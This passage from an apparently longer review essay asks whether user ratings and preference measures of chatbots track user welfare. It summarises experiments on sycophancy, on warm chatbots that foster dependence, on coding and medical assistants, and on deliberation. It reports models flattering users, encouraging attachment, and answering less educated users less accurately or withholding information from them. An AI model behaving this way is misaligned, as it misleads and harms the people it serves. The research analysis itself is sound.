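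The account contains no figures, and OpenAI did not measure whether the update harmed anyone. The update combined several changes, so nobody can say how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ratings can help identify bad answers even if they are a poor target for training.

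Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how common flattery is in 11 widely used models, then tested its effects experimentally. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said on average that the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of cases. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, had already found that five older chatbots agreed with opinions put to them about three times as often as they disagreed.

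Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 804 people imagined being someone who had asked a forum for advice about a conflict and been blamed by its readers. They then read a reply that either endorsed their actions or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do or to endorse them less. The table shows how average ratings with the flattering version differed from those with the other version.

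| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the two versions by user ratings would therefore pick the one that made people less willing to apologise or make amends.

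It is harder to establish whether this left the participants worse off. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers used the opinion of a Reddit forum as the standard of right and wrong. For the real ones, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to back down. The researchers also asked people what they intended to do but did not check whether they later apologised. But the ratings and the intentions moved in opposite directions in both experiments, and the result held after adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The first experiment suggests that hiring outside annotators would not remove the problem, because people preferred flattery even about a conflict that was not their own.

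### A month with a chatbot

Other experiments followed people for long enough to see whether their opinion of a chatbot changed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each person to one version and to either emotional or political conversations.

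In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the others. Most ratings used in training come from a single session, so they overstate how much people will keep liking a relationship-seeking chatbot.

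Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they wanted AI companionship more. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern found in addiction. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

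None of this improved people's health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one measure of emotional health. The warm and cool versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on this measure, with a margin of error of 0.05, so the study could have detected even a modest benefit. A similar measure of loneliness and social connection also showed no clear difference.

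After each session, participants rated how likeable and how helpful the model had been. The two ratings led to different results, and one of them agreed with the health measure.

| Comparison | Likeable (out of 100) | Helpful (out of 100) | Emotional health (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding versions | +5.4 | +0.2 | 0.00 |
| Emotional against political conversations | +2.1 | −4.3 | −0.06 |

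People liked the relationship-seeking versions more but did not find them more helpful, and their health was no better. Compared with people who talked about politics, those who had emotional conversations liked them slightly more but found them less helpful, and ended the month in slightly worse emotional health. A developer might therefore learn more about welfare by asking whether an answer helped than by asking whether people liked it. However, two comparisons in one trial are not enough to establish this, and the second compares topics rather than models.

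Companies also treat heavy use as a sign of success, and OpenAI looked at usage when it tested the GPT-4o update. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution about this measure. The researchers, four of whom work at OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open conversation. At the end, people who had spent more time on it each day were lonelier, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot than those who had spent less, after adjusting for how they had started.

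The researchers did not randomise how long people talked, so loneliness may have led to more use rather than the other way round. The study also had no group without a chatbot. People randomly assigned an expressive voice spent the most time with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, they were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, although these advantages faded with heavier use. All these differences were small. Time spent is therefore not a reliable sign that users are better or worse off.

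### Programmers and patients

Programming gives a more objective outcome, because researchers can run the finished code and time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The table combines both kinds of help for the three model families that offered both. The last column compares the average time per task with the 400 seconds that programmers took without AI.

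| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | −64 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | −78 seconds |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but the figures only partly support this. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure of preference and also saved the most time. The mismatch comes from the two CodeLlama models. Programmers preferred the smaller one but worked faster with the larger one. With 25 to 35 people per condition, many of these differences are uncertain. Only GPT-3.5 saved a statistically significant amount of time compared with working without AI. Programmers accepted significantly fewer suggestions from the larger CodeLlama than from GPT-3.5. They also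 accepted fewer from it than from the smaller CodeLlama, but that difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later without random assignment, had the highest helpfulness rating of all the models (6.9) but saved no more time than GPT-3.5.

Two faults in the larger CodeLlama help explain the mismatch. Programmers complained that its suggestions ignored the code they had already written, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'. These faults annoyed people without slowing them down much overall. The researchers also checked whether accepted code was still in the program up to a minute later, and found that code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than code from the smaller one. This measure agreed with the time programmers saved, unlike the rate at which they first accepted suggestions.

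In medicine, a model's test results can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 British adults read descriptions of everyday illnesses and decided what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website.

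Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was worse than the group without the models, and they chose care no better than that group did. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important facts. Across the whole study, the models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but only about a third of their suggestions were correct, and people were not good at picking out the correct ones.

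Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results did not predict which illnesses real people would find difficult. An AI judge that stands in for users may be as misleading about outcomes as it can be about opinions.

A model can help people a great deal in other circumstances. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those who used a model listed the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those who did not. Students probably know better than most patients which facts to give a model and which suggestions to reject. If so, the model could widen the gap between people with and without medical training, and a single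 average would not show this.

The models in Bean's study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, but better models may not be enough. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 medical cases, without users. It found no overall improvement in the newer models, and the best model reached 74 percent accuracy. These tests also predate the strongest current models. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that evidence from real users was limited. Studies of chatbots that assess symptoms relied mainly on what people reported or intended, and seldom on what they did.

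### Do the representation measures predict anything?

All of these experiments concern ratings, use or test results. The studies behind OpinionQA, OvertonBench, PRISM and HUMAINE collected survey answers, ratings or votes, and none measured whether people later understood an issue better, made better decisions or felt better. The case for treating survey match, coverage and worst-group satisfaction as measures of welfare therefore rests on argument and on experiments designed for other purposes.

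The flattery experiment is one of the closest studies on coverage. Cheng and colleagues found that, of the two versions, the flattering one was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. People rated it more highly and became less willing to make amends. This fits the idea that broader answers lead to better decisions even when users like them less, but the experiment does not isolate coverage, because the flattering version also told people that they were right. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same verdict and vary only whether the reply explained the other side.

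Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared the effects of talking to an AI model with those of a deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its opinions, reads balanced material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinions again. The researchers considered a model's influence more likely to be legitimate if it resembled that of a deliberative poll. They took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots, and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a set of the proposals, and the rest discussed travel.

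Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots, and it did not appear among people who had discussed travel. But the polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, while the conversations with models had no such effect (a change of +0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a model may challenge people less than a stranger with opposing views would, but they did not test this.

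Participants rated the models very differently. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most qualities. Yet Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in how the models changed people's views. The ratings were therefore little guide to influence, although the study had only about 43 people per combination of model and topic and could have missed moderate differences.

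The experiment did not compare one-sided answers with balanced ones either. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the expected direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They do not want developers to train models towards a higher score, and they recommend testing separately whether models represent different viewpoints fairly. A deliberative poll is not a neutral standard, since someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing. A model with better information might also rightly move people the other way.

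Ordinary surveys record opinions before any deliberation, and the deliberative polls found that people revise some of those opinions after reading about an issue and debating it. A model that matches the survey answers perfectly will therefore reproduce views that many people would change if they had the chance. This doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to predict a survey, but it weakens the case for treating a close survey match as a sign that the model serves people well.

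### A harm that opinion measures cannot detect

The representation measures mostly cover questions on which people reasonably disagree, but a model can also treat groups unequally when it answers factual questions. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested performed worse for users with less formal education or weaker English. The drop was largest for users with both disadvantages and much smaller for more educated users from outside the United States. One model, Claude, also withheld information more often from less educated users. These models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

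Measures of opinion would not detect that a model answers one group less accurately than another. Survey match uses questions without a correct answer, and coverage counts the views that people hold, whether or not they are true. Satisfaction scores could reveal the difference only if people noticed the errors. Suppose that a model answers 90 percent of one group's factual questions correctly and 70 percent of another's. If neither group can tell which answers are wrong, both might report a satisfaction of 0.8. Worst-group satisfaction would then be 0.8 and the gap between the groups would be 0, although the second group receives wrong answers three times as often.

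Lack of information can lead people to prefer answers that leave them worse off, and it affects some groups more than others because the people most likely to be misled are often those least able to check. The study also suggests that training on human preferences may encourage models to give less accurate answers to less educated users. In principle, testers can detect this simply by asking the same factual questions on behalf of different kinds of user and comparing the share of correct answers.

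### How strong is the evidence for each measure?

The grades below refer only to the link between each measure and user welfare. A measure with a poor grade may still describe opinions or votes well.

| Measure | Most relevant evidence | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of helpfulness | It agreed with health outcomes in Kirk's trial. Programmers' ratings picked out the model that saved most time but misordered the other two. | Moderate for practical tasks, uncertain elsewhere |
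| Win rate and other votes on which answer people like | People favoured flattering advice and, at first, warm chatbots that brought no health benefit. Thumbs up contributed to the GPT-4o update. | Poor for personal advice, mixed for other tasks |
| Coverage | Replies that left out the other person's perspective went with less willingness to make amends, but they also contained flattery. | Weak but encouraging |
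| Survey match | Deliberation changes some of the answers that a model would be matching. | Untested in the studies above, with some reason for doubt |
| Worst-group satisfaction | Users may not notice that a model gives their group less accurate answers. | Untested in the studies above, with a known blind spot |

The grade for the win rate is the least certain, because these experiments used thumbs, ratings of single replies or ratings by people who had talked to the model, not blind pairwise votes by paid annotators. Annotators who see a flattering reply next to a frank one might notice the flattery and penalise it. Distortion and pairwise calibration don't measure whether users are better off, since both take people's satisfaction or votes as given. A method with no distortion will give people bad advice if that is what satisfies them.

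### The missing trial

A trial could compare the measures directly by giving people versions of a model that score well on different measures. It could use the three models from the earlier example and add Model 4, which finds out which view the user holds and gives only that view. With the earlier satisfaction values, Model 4 has the following scores among the hundred people.

| Measure | Model 4's score | Best of Models 1 to 3 |
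| --- | --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction | 1 | 0.6 |
| Worst-group satisfaction | 1 | 0.6 |
| Votes against Model 3 | 100% | 60% (Model 1) |
| Distance of its answers from the population's views | 0 | 0 (Model 2) |
| Coverage of a single answer | 1/3 | 3/3 (Model 3) |

Model 4 comes first or ties for first on every score except coverage. Its answers match the population's mix of views, because 60 people hear A, 30 hear B and 10 hear C. If agreeing with everybody is bad for them, four of these five scores would not show it.

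Researchers would randomly assign adults to one of the four versions, all built from the same underlying model so that nothing else differed. A fifth group would use their usual sources, as in Bean's study. Everyone would discuss the same kinds of question for at least four weeks, because the appeal of warm chatbots faded only with repeated use. The questions would cover contested values, facts, and decisions in the participants' own lives. The researchers would need to recruit enough people with less education, people with a different first language and people with minority opinions, and to randomise within each group.

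After each session, participants would rate the answer, say how well it represented their view and compare it with another version's answer, so that the researchers could calculate every measure from the same people. The outcomes would come later and from other sources:

- a test of relevant facts
- how well participants can explain an opposing view, judged by people who hold it
- whether participants still stand by their decisions three months later
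- wellbeing and loneliness on standard questionnaires
- in conflicts, an account from the other person, if both agree to take part.

The last outcome is the hardest to collect, but it is the only one that directly measures effects on people who never used the model.

The researchers would rank the four versions by each measure and check which ranking best predicts the outcomes. Four versions can be ordered in only 24 ways, so with several measures and outcomes, some rankings would match by luck. Repeating the comparison across a dozen topics and naming the main outcome for each kind of question in advance would both guard against this.

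The trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, researchers need roughly

people per version = 16 / d²

That is 400 people for a difference of 0.2 and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Finding out whether a version affects two equally large groups differently takes four times as many people for the same size of difference. With four versions and a comparison group, detecting a difference of 0.2 in how a version affects the two groups would therefore take about 8,000 people. Adjusting for participants' starting points would reduce the number, and small groups would increase it unless the researchers recruited extra people from them. HUMAINE recruited more people than that, but for single comparisons rather than a month of conversations.

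Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen new models with simulated users, which are cheaper than human participants, and to run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. Bean's simulated patients did far better than real ones, so this screen could miss failures that affect real users. Before it could be relied on, the screen would have to reproduce the results of a human trial for each group separately.

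Comparing Models 3 and 4 would reveal the most. If people who heard only their own view gave higher ratings but later knew less, regretted more decisions and got on worse with others, developers would have good reason to accept lower ratings for broader answers. If those people did just as well on every outcome as people who got broader answers, the defenders of preferences would have much stronger evidence than they have now, and supporters of coverage would need a reason other than the welfare of individual users.
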